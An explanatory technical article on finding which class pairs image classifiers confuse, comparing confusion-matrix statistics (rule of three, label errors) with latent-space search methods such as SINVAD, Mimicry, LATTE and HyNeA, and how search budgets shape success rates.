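# Finding the class pairs a neural network confuses: targeted search compared with the confusion matrix

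## What does a confusion matrix show, and what can it miss?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animals and objects. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings adjusted during training on labelled examples, rather than from hand-written rules. They confuse some pairs of classes much more often than others. For example, they misread a handwritten 4 as a 9 far more often than as a 0. Anyone who wants to rely on a classifier or repair one needs to know which classes it confuses. The usual method is to run it on some thousands of labelled images and count the mistakes. A newer method changes an image of one class until the classifier assigns it to another, on the assumption that the classifier is more likely to confuse the pairs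 for which this is easy. The newer method is worth trying mostly because of the limits of the usual one.

### From scores to counts

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, write a classifier as a function from images to class scores. Each image is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. For MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, the grid is 28 by 28, or 784 numbers. The function returns one non-negative score per class, and the scores add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, $N_c(i) = \arg\max N_p(i)$, where $N_p(i)$ is the list of scores for image $i$. A classifier that scores an image 0.60 for "4" and 0.38 for "9" predicts "4", and it makes the same prediction when the scores are 0.99 for "4" and 0.01 for "9".

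If a network classifies one image as "4" and another as "9", its answer must change somewhere on any smooth path between them. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top-scoring class changes. Kang and colleagues use the gap between the two highest scores as a rough measure of how close an image is to this boundary.

To count mistakes, one needs a test set: images that played no part in training, each with a label that states its class. The confusion matrix is a table of the results. In the usual layout, which Görtler, Hohman and colleagues (2022), in *Neo*, also follow, rows stand for true classes and columns for predicted ones. Here is an invented example with 100 apples, 200 oranges and 100 lemons:

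| True class | Predicted apple | Predicted orange | Predicted lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| Orange | 6 | 190 | 4 |
| Lemon | 0 | 9 | 91 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 373 out of 400. Every other cell belongs to a class pair, which consists of a source class, to which the image belongs, and a target class, which the classifier gives instead. The pair is ordered, so apple to orange and orange to apple have separate cells. Their counts are close, at 7 and 6, but there are twice as many oranges as apples. Dividing each count by its row total gives the targeted error rate, the share of the source class's test images that the classifier assigns to the target class. This rate is 7% for apple to orange and 3% for orange to apple.

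Real classifiers, too, can confuse a pair of classes more often in one direction than the other. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with 1,000 test images per class. One of its networks labeled 104 shirts as T-shirts but only 62 T-shirts as shirts. The same network classified all 1,000 sandals correctly, so the sandal row is zero everywhere except on the diagonal.

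Görtler and colleagues surveyed 20 machine learning practitioners at Apple. Of these, 14 gave model evaluation as their main reason for using confusion matrices, and 7 used them to look for patterns in the errors. Görtler and colleagues also note that improving a model moves counts onto the diagonal, which makes the remaining confusions harder to find.

### Why an empty cell is weak evidence

In the fruit example, the classifier labeled no lemons as apples, but the true error rate could still be above zero. Suppose that rate is $p$, and the test images are independent draws from the kind of image the classifier will be used on. The chance that $n$ lemons produce no such error is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5% chance of an empty cell solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,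 the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about $3/n$. With 100 lemons that is 3%, the same as the observed rate for orange to apple. So we can't conclude from the empty cell that the classifier mistakes lemons for apples less often than it mistakes oranges for apples.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. People who monitor drug safety use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also works for subgroups of patients. A row of a confusion matrix is likewise a subgroup of the test images, so $n$ is the number of test images of the source class, not the size of the whole test set.

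MNIST has 10,000 test images, roughly 1,000 per digit, so an empty cell there bounds the error rate for that pair at about 0.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that reads a million 4s could misread 3,000 of them as the same wrong digit. A real rate of 0.1% would leave the cell empty in 37% of test sets of this size. The 0.3% bound also holds only for a single pair picked in advance. A bound that covers all 90 pairs of different digits at once, with the same confidence, is about $7.5/n$, or 0.75%.

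The MNIST confusion matrix that Kang and colleagues print has very small error counts. Their classifier made 81 errors on the 10,000 images. Of the 90 cells off the diagonal, 50 are empty and another 21 hold a single image. The largest count is 7, for 4s that it classified as 9s, and it classified 9s as 4s six times. A count of one is hardly more reliable than a count of zero, since its 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 5.6 images. These counts are decent evidence for ranking 4 to 9 near the top, but they are too small to rank most of the other pairs.

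With enough classes, most cells off the diagonal are certain to be empty, because there are far more of them than test images. ImageNet, long the standard benchmark for image classification, has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its 50,000 validation images. The confusion matrix therefore has a million cells, of which 999,000 lie off the diagonal. A classifier with 81.6% accuracy makes about 9,200 errors, and each error can fill at most one cell, so at least 99% of the off-diagonal cells are empty, whichever classes it confuses. Even a classifier that got every image wrong would leave at least about 95% of them empty.

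More accurate models leave more of the confusion matrix empty because they make fewer errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, measured an accuracy of 91.3% on the original labels for the network EVA-02, over the 48,114 images that show any ImageNet class. That is about 4,170 errors, which can fill at most 0.4% of the off-diagonal cells. Each empty cell is also weaker evidence than on MNIST, because with only 50 images per class, the true confusion rate could still be as high as about 6% ($3/50$, at 95% confidence).

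The real number of empty cells is higher still, because errors cluster in certain parts of the matrix. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, reordered the confusion matrices of several ImageNet networks by similarity. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks along the diagonal, one for natural objects and one for artefacts, with smaller blocks inside each. This pattern makes some empty cells stronger evidence than the rule of three allows. If a network labels hardly any of thousands of animal images as vehicles, it probably rarely mistakes a particular dog breed for a particular truck. But that is evidence about groups of classes. Among 100 similar-looking dog breeds, where confusions are likely, there are 9,900 ordered pairs and only 5,000 test images, and pooling the cells would hide which breeds are confused with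 which.

### What the filled cells leave out

The nonzero cells can also mislead, because the "true class" of a test image is whatever label the makers of the test set gave it, and some of those labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. MNIST had 15 errors in 10,000 images and ImageNet had 2,916 in 50,000, about 6%. Experts then checked a sample of the ImageNet images that the algorithm had not flagged and rejected 16% of the labels, which puts the total nearer 20%. Volkov and colleagues, who had trained annotators relabel the full set, found about 12%. The estimates differ partly because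 people disagree about what counts as an error when several ImageNet classes appear in the same image, as they do in a third of the images.

Even a few per cent of bad labels can distort a confusion matrix, because they are concentrated among the errors. A classifier that correctly recognises a mislabelled image is marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect using the new ImageNet labels. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all validation images. That share rose to 28% among the quarter of images that ResNet-50, a widely used older network, got wrong, and to 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. More than a quarter of the errors in ResNet-50's confusion matrix are therefore in the wrong row, whatever the network answered.

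MNIST has fewer label errors, but classifiers also make fewer errors on it. Northcutt and colleagues found ten test digits for which the crowd workers agreed on a different label. If the classifier of Kang and colleagues gave the workers' label for all ten, then ten of its 81 errors, about one in eight, were correct answers.

These false counts are also hard to spot, because people mix up the same classes that classifiers do. In an example from Northcutt and colleagues, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player". A mislabelled image therefore tends to fall in a cell where a real confusion would be plausible. Some ImageNet classes are also duplicates. Volkov and colleagues treat "laptop" and "notebook computer" as equivalent, so a count between those two doesn't measure the classifier's ability to tell different things apart.

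Wrong labels can hide real confusions as well as create false ones. If a network has learned to make the same mistake as the labellers, the matrix counts its wrong answer as correct. There is some evidence that larger networks repeat labellers' mistakes more often. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on only the ImageNet images for which people agreed on a corrected label. NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

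Even with perfect labels, a confusion matrix records only which class scored highest, not the margin. Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* that because only the top prediction is counted, a classifier that makes no errors has a purely diagonal matrix, however similar some of its classes may be. An image of a 4 that scores 0.51 for "4" and 0.49 for "9" adds one to the diagonal, just like an image that scores 0.99 for "4". How much information this discards depends on the task. Kang and colleagues found that the gap between the top two scores averaged 0.996 on MNIST test images but only 0.20 on ImageNet-32, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Near-misses must therefore be common on ImageNet-32, but the confusion matrix doesn't show them. Measures built from the class scores try to recover this information.

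### Searching instead of waiting

A bigger test set can reveal errors in cells that were empty, but rare errors take many images to find. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs at rate $p$ requires about $3/p$ images of the source class. An error that happens once in a thousand images therefore requires 3,000 images, or 3 million for all of ImageNet's classes, each with a label that somebody has checked. Nearly all of them would be easy images that the classifier gets right.

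The alternative is to build the inputs with a generative model, a network that learns from example images how to produce new ones of the same kind. Choosing pixels at random would not work, because almost every possible 28 by 28 grid looks like static. A common type of generative model is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. It has an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers called its code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The space of all codes is called the latent space. Training pushes the decoder to rebuild the original images and keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that codes between those of the training images also tend to decode into sensible images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator, which serves as the decoder, produces images from random codes, and the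 discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. A basic GAN has no encoder, so finding the code of a given image takes extra work.

Blending two digits shows how pixel space and latent space differ in practice. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) averaged two images pixel by pixel and got one digit laid over the other. When they averaged the images' latent codes and decoded the result, they got intermediate shapes that still looked somewhat like handwriting. Small steps in the latent space therefore change an image in roughly the ways real images differ, although a decoder only approximates the images it learned from and can produce images that belong to no class.

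Once candidate inputs can be generated, the classifier's answers can guide the choice of the next one. *Generating latent space aware test cases for neural networks* (2025) reports that its method found up to 75 times as many failing inputs as random sampling of the latent space, on MNIST and a set of German traffic signs. This best-case figure comes from a comparison with random codes rather than real photographs, but it suggests that most tests chosen by undirected sampling are wasted.

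A targeted search for one class pair starts from an image of the source class and changes it step by step until the classifier outputs the target class or the search reaches its budget, a limit on the number of steps or the size of the change. Repeating the search from many starting images gives every pair a success rate, including the 50 pairs with no errors among 10,000 test digits. SINVAD runs such searches in the latent space of a VAE. Kang and colleagues expected the success rate to differ between pairs, much as a person can easily draw a 4 that looks like a 9 but struggles to draw a 3 that looks like a 4.

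## How does a search move an input from one class to another?

SINVAD searches for such images with a genetic algorithm, which scores a batch of candidates, keeps the best, and makes the next batch by combining and randomly altering them. The candidates are latent codes rather than images. For MNIST, Kang and colleagues trained a VAE that describes each digit with 400 numbers instead of 784 pixels. Changing one of these numbers redraws part of the digit, whereas a pixel-level attack adds noise.

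A search that starts from a 4 and aims for a 9 runs as follows:

1. Take a 4 from the test set as the seed and encode it. Call its code $R$.
2. Make a starting population by adding noise to copies of $R$. Each of the 400 numbers gets its own random draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Decode every code into an image and run the classifier on it.
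4. Give every image a score, called its fitness. Lower is better.
5. Keep the ten codes with the best scores.
6. Pick two of the ten at random, cut both at the same place, and join the first part of one to the second part of the other. This is single-point crossover.
7. Mutate the resulting child by adding a little noise to its numbers.
8. Reset some of the child's numbers, chosen at random, to their values in $R$.
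9. Repeat steps 6 to 8 until there are enough children, add them to the ten survivors, and go back to step 3.

After a fixed number of generations, the program outputs the best image. Step 8 resets some numbers to their old values because the starting noise changes all 400, and many of those changes probably have nothing to do with turning a 4 into a 9. If the classifier still classifies the image as a 9 after a reset, the search has found a smaller change that works. Kang and colleagues found that the resets sped up the search significantly. They also use a simpler method, hill climbing, which alters one number at a time and keeps the change if the score improves. They preferred the genetic algorithm for moving images between classes because it changed the images less in their trials.

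Each new code requires one run of the classifier, so the number of children and the number of generations together determine how many runs a search needs. The paper's algorithm listing includes both as parameters but gives no values for them. Kang and colleagues keep the experiment code in notebooks in a public repository, coinse/SINVAD.

### The fitness function

Let $i_0$ be the seed image, $i$ a candidate image, $t$ the target class, $N_c(i)$ the class that the classifier gives to $i$, and $E$ the encoder. The targeted fitness function of Kang and colleagues is

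$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N_c(i) \neq t \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An image that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class gets the worst possible score. Any other image is scored by the distance between its code and the seed's code. Suppose the seed is a 4, the target is "9", and the classifier assigns "9" to two candidates, at distances 12 and 8 from the seed. The one at distance 8 scores better because it is more like the seed. The algorithm therefore has to find an image classified as "9" first, and then it moves that image toward the seed for as long as the classification stays "9", which tends to leave the final image close to the decision boundary.

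An untargeted version gives a finite score to any image whose predicted class differs from the seed's, so the search ends up wherever the classifier's prediction changes most easily. Kang and colleagues use the targeted version to measure a particular class pair.

Both versions of the search use only the predicted class, so they would work on a classifier that returned just a label, with no scores and no access to its internals. This is convenient for testing somebody else's system, but the search ignores information that most classifiers provide.

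### Searching without a direction

The targeted function has a large flat region because every image outside the target class scores infinity, however close it is to being accepted. If the target is "9", a candidate with scores of 0.51 for "4" and 0.49 for "9" gets the same fitness as one with 0.999 for "4" and 0.001 for "9", or one that the network classifies as "7". Until a candidate reaches the target class, all of them are tied and the search chooses the ten survivors arbitrarily. This follows from the formula; Kang and colleagues don't report how often their searches got stuck in this region.

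In this phase the search amounts to random sampling around the seed. If each candidate in the starting population has a chance $p$ of landing in the target class, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates lands there is $1-(1-p)^n$. For example, with a population of 100, this chance is 63% when $p$ is 1% and about 10% when $p$ is 0.1%. Success rates can therefore differ widely between class pairs even when only the first generation matters, and the differences would reflect how much of the space around the seeds the classifier assigns to each target class.

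The starting noise adds a standard normal value to each of a code's 400 numbers, which moves the code by about $\sqrt{400} = 20$. If the codes follow the bell-shaped distribution that VAE training pushes them toward, the codes of two unrelated digits are about $\sqrt{800} \approx 28$ apart, so a first-generation candidate is about 70% as far from its seed as a randomly chosen digit would be. This figure is rough because VAEs often leave some of their latent numbers unused, and noise in those doesn't affect the image. Still, the first generation consists of widely varied drawings rather than slightly altered 4s.

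Later generations explore much less. The algorithm sets the mutation size to 0.1 when the best score has changed and multiplies the size by 0.7 when it hasn't. Smaller steps help to fine-tune a candidate that has reached the target. But if no candidate has reached it, the best score stays at infinity, so the algorithm keeps shrinking the mutations. After ten such generations the mutation size has fallen from 0.1 to below 0.003. Even if the search ran forever, these mutations together would add noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 to each number, compared with 1 for the starting noise.

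The resets further hinder a search that hasn't yet succeeded, because they move the children back toward the seed, where the classifier is most likely to output "4". If half of each child's numbers are reset, a code that was 20 away from the seed produces a child about 14 away, and another round of resets reduces the distance to about 10. Only crossover can still produce a large change in a new direction, and it can only recombine values from the first generation. So whether a search succeeds probably depends largely on the early candidates.

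That conclusion depends on how the code implements mutation, which the printed listing leaves ambiguous. The listing updates the mutation size but doesn't use it in the line that adds the noise. According to the text, the noise is small and is added only to the numbers that matter most. But the comparison that picks these numbers, as the paper defines it, selects those equal to the seed's, which are mostly the ones just reset. Taken literally, the listing would keep adding full-strength noise to reset numbers, and the search would keep exploring.

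There is independent evidence that the mutations shrink in practice. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) ran SINVAD on five image collections to compare it with their own method. They describe how the mutation size decreases when progress stalls, and they found that this eventually makes the program stop early. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on ten classes of ImageNet, SINVAD stopped after using the smallest possible part of its budget. Allowing more classifier runs wouldn't help a search that stops this early.

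A second comparison gives similar evidence. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) allowed 10,000 test images for each of 100 seeds and counted any change of predicted class as a failure. SINVAD found a failure for 29% to 44% of the seeds, depending on the classifier, while two competing methods found one for at least 98%. A flat fitness function would explain SINVAD's lower rate, but so might other differences between the tools, including the generative models they use.

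Kang and colleagues had already noted in the workshop paper that targeted searches often fail, and they treated this as useful because the failure rate distinguishes one class pair from another. The flat region doesn't undermine that idea, but it means a failed search may have missed an image a little further away. A search that used the classifier's scores would have a better chance of finding it.

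### Following the classifier's scores

Weißl and colleagues designed such a search, called Mimicry. It uses a StyleGAN, a type of GAN that converts its random code into a stack of layers and then generates the image from them. In the version they describe, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. Their StyleGANs are also conditional, so they can generate images of a chosen class.

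Mimicry begins by generating an image of the source class. If the classifier already gets this image wrong, Mimicry discards it and generates another. It then looks up the class with the second-highest score and generates an image of that class as well. If the first image is a 5 and the runner-up is "6", Mimicry now has the layers of a 5, $w_0$, and the layers of a 6, $w_g$. It blends them:

$$w' = \kappa w_0 + (1-\kappa) w_g.$$

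The result is the original 5 when $\kappa = 1$ and the 6 when $\kappa = 0$. Each layer has its own weight, so a blend can take most of its shape from one image and most of its texture from the other. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random sets of weights and improves them over many generations.

To rank the blends, Mimicry uses the scores of the two classes. Writing $y_s$ for the source class's score and $y_t$ for the target's, the quantity to minimise is

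$$\frac{|y_s - y_t|}{y_s + y_t}.$$

Scores of 0.98 and 0.01 give 0.98, scores of 0.90 and 0.09 give 0.82, and a tie gives 0. SINVAD's function would give infinity for both of the first two images. With this function, the second image gets a better value than the first, so the algorithm can build on it even though the classifier still assigns both to the source class. A second objective rewards blends whose weights differ from those tried before, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one solution.

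The two methods also have different goals. SINVAD searches for an image close to the seed that the classifier assigns to the target class. Mimicry searches for an image with equal scores for the two classes, and its result may fall on either side of the boundary. If a search from "5" to "6" ended at an image that scores 0.501 for "5" and 0.499 for "6", that would be an excellent result for Mimicry but a failure under SINVAD's definition.

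Two classes can also tie when the image is nowhere near the boundary between them. If "5" and "6" both score 0.05 and "8" scores 0.90, the formula still gives a perfect 0. Weißl and colleagues checked how often the source class had dropped out of the top two. For Mimicry this happened in at most 1% of cases on four of the image collections and in 7% on ImageNet. For SINVAD it happened in 1% on MNIST and 59% on ImageNet. They call this share the "escape ratio". It is different from SINVAD's class escape rate, which measures how often searches reach their target class.

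Weißl and colleagues describe SINVAD as untargeted, which is true of the version of its fitness function that accepts any new class, but not of the one Kang and colleagues use to compare class pairs. Mimicry is less targeted than SINVAD in one respect, because its user doesn't choose the target. The target is the class that the classifier scores second highest, and it can change during the search. If blending a 5 with a 6 raises the score for "8" above the score for "6", Mimicry can move toward the boundary with 8 instead. Weißl and colleagues deliberately allow this so that a search can escape dead ends and take the nearest available boundary.

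This flexibility and the richer generator make Mimicry slower than SINVAD. With a budget of 15,000 classifier runs per search, Mimicry took about 79 seconds on MNIST, compared with 3.3 seconds for SINVAD. On ImageNet the times were about 413 and 8 seconds.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, a follow-up by Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), replaces the evolutionary algorithm with a binary search over a single mixing weight, where 0 gives the source image and 1 gives the image of a rival class. The program tries the midpoint, checks whether the predicted class has changed, and continues with the half that must contain the change. Ten steps locate the change to within about a thousandth of the weight's range. This takes very little compute, but it assumes that the prediction changes only once as the weight increases. If the prediction goes from "5" to "8", back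 to "5", and then to "6", the search could miss the first change.

Merabishvili and colleagues also look beyond the second choice. Their method tries several of the highest-scoring rival classes and stops at the first one that yields an acceptable image that is also similar enough to the source image. The classifier can assign the image to any class other than the source class, so blending a 5 with a 6 can count as a success even if the classifier labels the result an 8.

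### Taking one step toward an anchor

LATTE, a method by Duan and colleagues, takes a single step instead of running a search loop. It uses a VQ-VAE, a variant of the VAE whose decoder only accepts codes assembled from a fixed vocabulary. LATTE encodes the seed and an image from another class, called the anchor, and takes one step along the straight line from the seed's code toward the anchor's. It then replaces each part of the resulting code with the nearest vocabulary entry, which is meant to keep the image plausible, and decodes it.

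The length of the step is fixed in advance. Duan and colleagues divide the line into ten equal segments and by default stop after three, so before rounding the new code is

$$z = z_{\text{seed}} + 0.3\,(z_{\text{anchor}} - z_{\text{seed}}).$$

They chose this length by experiment. Longer steps changed the classifier's prediction more often, but the gain levelled off after three or four segments, while the images kept moving away from their seeds. For one MNIST classifier, the average distance from the seed, measured with a separate vision network, grew from 0.11 at three segments to about 0.29 at five. Beyond five segments, the images resembled the anchor more than the seed.

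LATTE can't get stuck in a flat region, because it doesn't try to improve a candidate. It runs the classifier once on each image and moves on to the next anchor. It uses no feedback, but it does have information about where the target class lies, since a line to a real 9 leads toward that class. SINVAD's starting noise points in random directions, and in a space of 400 dimensions almost none of them lead toward any particular class. This difference may be the main reason LATTE changed the classifier's answer from every seed in the comparison with SINVAD, though it also had a generous budget of up to 10,000 anchors per seed.

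However, the anchor only sets the direction. LATTE counts a failure whenever the classifier's prediction differs from its prediction for the seed, so a step from a 4 toward a 0 counts even if the classifier labels the result a 9. This is reasonable for testing a classifier in general but would be misleading for comparing class pairs. A 4 that easily turns into a 9 would produce failures in many directions, and sorting those failures by anchor would make 4 to 0 look more confusable than it is.

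### Steering a diffusion model

VAEs and older GANs struggle with detailed photographs, so recent work has turned to diffusion models, which produce many of today's AI-generated images. A diffusion model is trained to remove increasing amounts of noise from images. To create a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. This process is hard to steer toward a particular kind of mistake because it has no short list of numbers to adjust.

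*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a method that adds a second network to a trained diffusion model. The second network is a copy of parts of the model and is connected to the original, whose own settings stay fixed. The connections start at zero, so at first the copy has no effect and the model generates an ordinary image. HyNeA then runs the classifier on that image and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the result is from what the user wants. It uses back-propagation, the same procedure that trains neural networks, to work out from the loss how to adjust the copy. It then generates the image again and repeats the process until the classifier makes the desired mistake.

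A similar design, ControlNet, trains its added network once, on a large set of images paired with instructions. HyNeA trains its added network separately for each test image, so it doesn't need such a set. This is useful because there is no ready-made set of mistakes that a classifier hasn't made yet. However, HyNeA's training needs more memory, because the loss depends on the finished image and the program has to trace its effect back through all of the denoising steps.

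HyNeA uses back-propagation to calculate how a small change in each adjustable setting would affect the loss, which guides the search much more precisely than the other methods do. SINVAD only checks whether a candidate has reached the target, and Mimicry compares the scores of different blends. If the loss includes the classifier's scores, back-propagation normally has to pass through the classifier too, which rules out systems that can only be queried from outside.

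HyNeA also has no seed in the usual sense. It starts from random noise, so the source class has to come from the image the model generates before any steering. The goal is to change the classifier's answer while preserving the image's original meaning. For all of these methods, human raters have to judge whether the generated images keep their meaning.

### Which searches can cover every class pair?

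A table with one entry per class pair, like the confusion matrix, requires a search that can aim at any target from any source. The methods differ in how much would have to change for that:

| Method | Target class in the published version | What it takes to cover every pair |
|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | Any class the user names | Nothing |
| Mimicry | The classifier's second choice, which may change | Fix the target in advance |
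| Merabishvili and colleagues | The first of several top rivals that works | Try every class, and require that class as the answer |
| LATTE | Anchors from all other classes, but any changed answer counts | Count only answers that match the anchor's class |
| HyNeA | Depends on the loss the user sets | Use a loss that rewards the chosen class |

Mimicry favors the nearest class, which is a problem for this purpose. If the classifier's second choice for most 4s is "9", nearly all searches from 4 will move toward 9, and hardly any will test 4 to 0. Counting where the searches end would show which class is nearest, but not how much harder the others are to reach. Weißl and colleagues consider favoring the nearest class an advantage, because many pairs have no meaningful boundary between them. Their example is a 7, which can plausibly turn into a 1 but probably not into an 8.

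They do mention the option of a fixed target, and a conditional StyleGAN can supply an image of any class. But we would then learn very little from the success rate. The path from a 4 to a 0 ends at a realistic 0, which the classifier will nearly always label correctly, so almost every search would succeed if it went far enough. It would be more informative to measure how far along the path the classifier's answer changes. LATTE avoids this problem by limiting the step to three tenths of the way, and SINVAD avoids it by starting without an example of the target class, so it has to find one by altering the seed.

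The time needed to cover every pair becomes a serious constraint when there are many classes. MNIST has 90 pairs, but ImageNet has 999,000. At the speeds Weißl and colleagues measured on ImageNet, running one search per pair on one machine would take about 13 years with Mimicry and about three months with SINVAD. Duan and colleagues timed LATTE at just over 50 seconds for 10,000 ImageNet tests, so it could try each pair once in about an hour and a half, but one attempt per pair is far too few to estimate a rate.

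## How is the success rate of a search defined, and what does it depend on?

To estimate a rate for a class pair, a tester has to repeat the search many times. Kang and colleagues made 1,000 attempts for every pair of MNIST digits and divided the number of successes by the number of attempts. They call the result the class escape rate. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, the class escape rate and the targeted error rate are

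$$\text{class escape rate} = \frac{k_{st}}{m_{st}}, \qquad \text{targeted error rate} = \frac{c_{st}}{n_s}.$$

The success rate of a search from source class $s$ to target class $t$ is $k_{st}/m_{st}$, where $k_{st}$ is the number of successful searches and $m_{st}$ is the number of attempts. The corresponding rate from the confusion matrix is $c_{st}/n_s$, where $c_{st}$ is the count in the matrix and $n_s$ is the number of test inputs of the source class. Both rates can be put in a table with source classes as rows and target classes as columns, but they have different denominators.

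The test set fixes $n_s$, which is 982 for the 4s in MNIST. The classifier of Kang and colleagues labelled seven of those images as 9s, so the targeted error rate for 4 to 9 is 0.7%. The tester chooses the number of attempts, $m_{st}$, and can make it as large as the computer allows. With 1,000 attempts and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±3 percentage points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because 1,000 attempts from 982 images must reuse some seeds, which reduces the effect of randomness in the search but adds no new handwriting samples.

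The classifier gives each test image exactly one class, so each row of the confusion matrix, including the diagonal, adds up to 100%. A 4 misclassified as a 9 can't also count as a 4 misclassified as a 7. But the same 4 can be the seed for searches toward all nine other digits, and all nine can succeed, so the success rates for one starting class can add up to more than 100%. A class escape rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the classifier will misclassify 60% of images in normal use.

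### What counts as a success

SINVAD's fitness function measures how far a candidate's code is from the seed's, but the class escape rate does not take this distance into account. An attempt succeeds if the classifier assigns the final image to the target class, whether the distance is 8 or 20. The codes of two unrelated digits are roughly 28 apart, so a successful image at distance 20 may look very different from the seed.

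With no limit on the distance from the seed, a perfect search would always succeed, because it could replace the seed with any image that the classifier assigns to the target class. Any rate below 100% is therefore due to the limits of the search, such as how many candidates it tries and how much noise it adds. The class escape rate depends on the classifier, the generative model and the search settings, so a rate of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the settings.

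Other searches do limit the size of the change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, altered individual pixels of MNIST digits. They counted a success only if the network gave the target class before the search had altered more than 14.5% of the pixels. The main definitions compare as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Denominator | Limit on the change |
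|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted error rate | Test inputs that the classifier assigns to the target | Test inputs of the source class | No change |
| SINVAD's class escape rate | Searches that end in the target class | Attempts for the pair | None |
| Success rate of Papernot and colleagues | Searches that end in the target class | Attempts for the pair | Share of pixels altered |
| LATTE's success rate per seed | Seeds with at least one changed prediction, to any class | Seeds | Fixed step length |
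| Mimicry's escape ratio | Results whose top two classes exclude the source class | Results | None |

Weißl and colleagues consider a low escape ratio good because it means that the final images are still related to the class they came from. Suppose a search from 4 to 9 ends at an image that scores 0.50 for "9", 0.45 for "7" and 0.05 for "4". This is a success for SINVAD's targeted search, because the classifier's answer is "9". But the image is near the boundary between 9 and 7, so it adds to the escape ratio.

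SINVAD's escape ratio was 0.01 on MNIST, 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.23 on a set of photographed house numbers, 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on ImageNet. Weißl and colleagues asked each tool for ten results from each of ten classes, so each ratio is based on about 100 images. The true ratio on ImageNet could plausibly be anything from 0.49 to 0.69, and Mimicry's score of 0 on MNIST is compatible with a true ratio of up to 0.03. Weißl and colleagues also treat SINVAD as untargeted, so its ratios don't directly describe searches with a fixed target. Still, the ratios suggest that on photographs, many of SINVAD's successes for a pair of classes could have little to do with the boundary between those two classes.

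### How the budget changes the rate

The formula for the first generation of a SINVAD search, $1-(1-p)^N$, can also serve as a simple model of a whole search that tries $N$ independent candidates, each with the same chance $p$ of success:

| Chance per candidate | $N=10$ | $N=100$ | $N=1{,}000$ | $N=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
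| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 100 candidates, the success rate differs clearly among the three pairs. With 10,000, it looks the same for all three, even though one is 50 times as easy to hit as another. The rate is most sensitive to differences between pairs when $p$ is near $1/N$, where it is about 63%. For example, with 100 candidates, doubling $p$ from 1% to 2% raises the rate from 63% to 87%, while doubling it from 5% to 10% raises it by less than one point.

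LATTE's perfect score in its comparison with SINVAD illustrates the problem. With a budget of 10,000 independent tests per seed, a search would change the prediction for more than 99% of the seeds even if each test had only a 0.05% chance of doing so.

In this simple model, the budget changes the gap between two pairs' success rates but never which is higher. In practice, seeds differ, since some people's 4s look much more like 9s than others', and the budget can then change the order. Suppose that for one pair, every seed has a 1% chance per candidate. For a second pair, a fifth of the seeds have a 10% chance and the rest have none, for an average of 2%. With one candidate per search, the second pair has twice the success rate of the first. The first overtakes it at about 19 candidates. With 100, the first reaches 63% and the second only 20%, because four fifths of the second pair's seeds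 can never succeed.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies this kind of problem in research on attacks that get chatbots to comply with harmful requests. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it had given its own method 392 responses per request and the rival only one. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates based on different numbers of attempts estimate different quantities, so a larger sample of requests would not make them comparable.

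They also showed that the spread of $p$ matters in practice by varying how randomly a language model chose its words. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the randomness. The more random settings lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, and those small chances added up over 49 responses.

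SINVAD's effective $N$ may be closer to its starting population size than to its total number of classifier runs, because the search probably explores very little in later generations.

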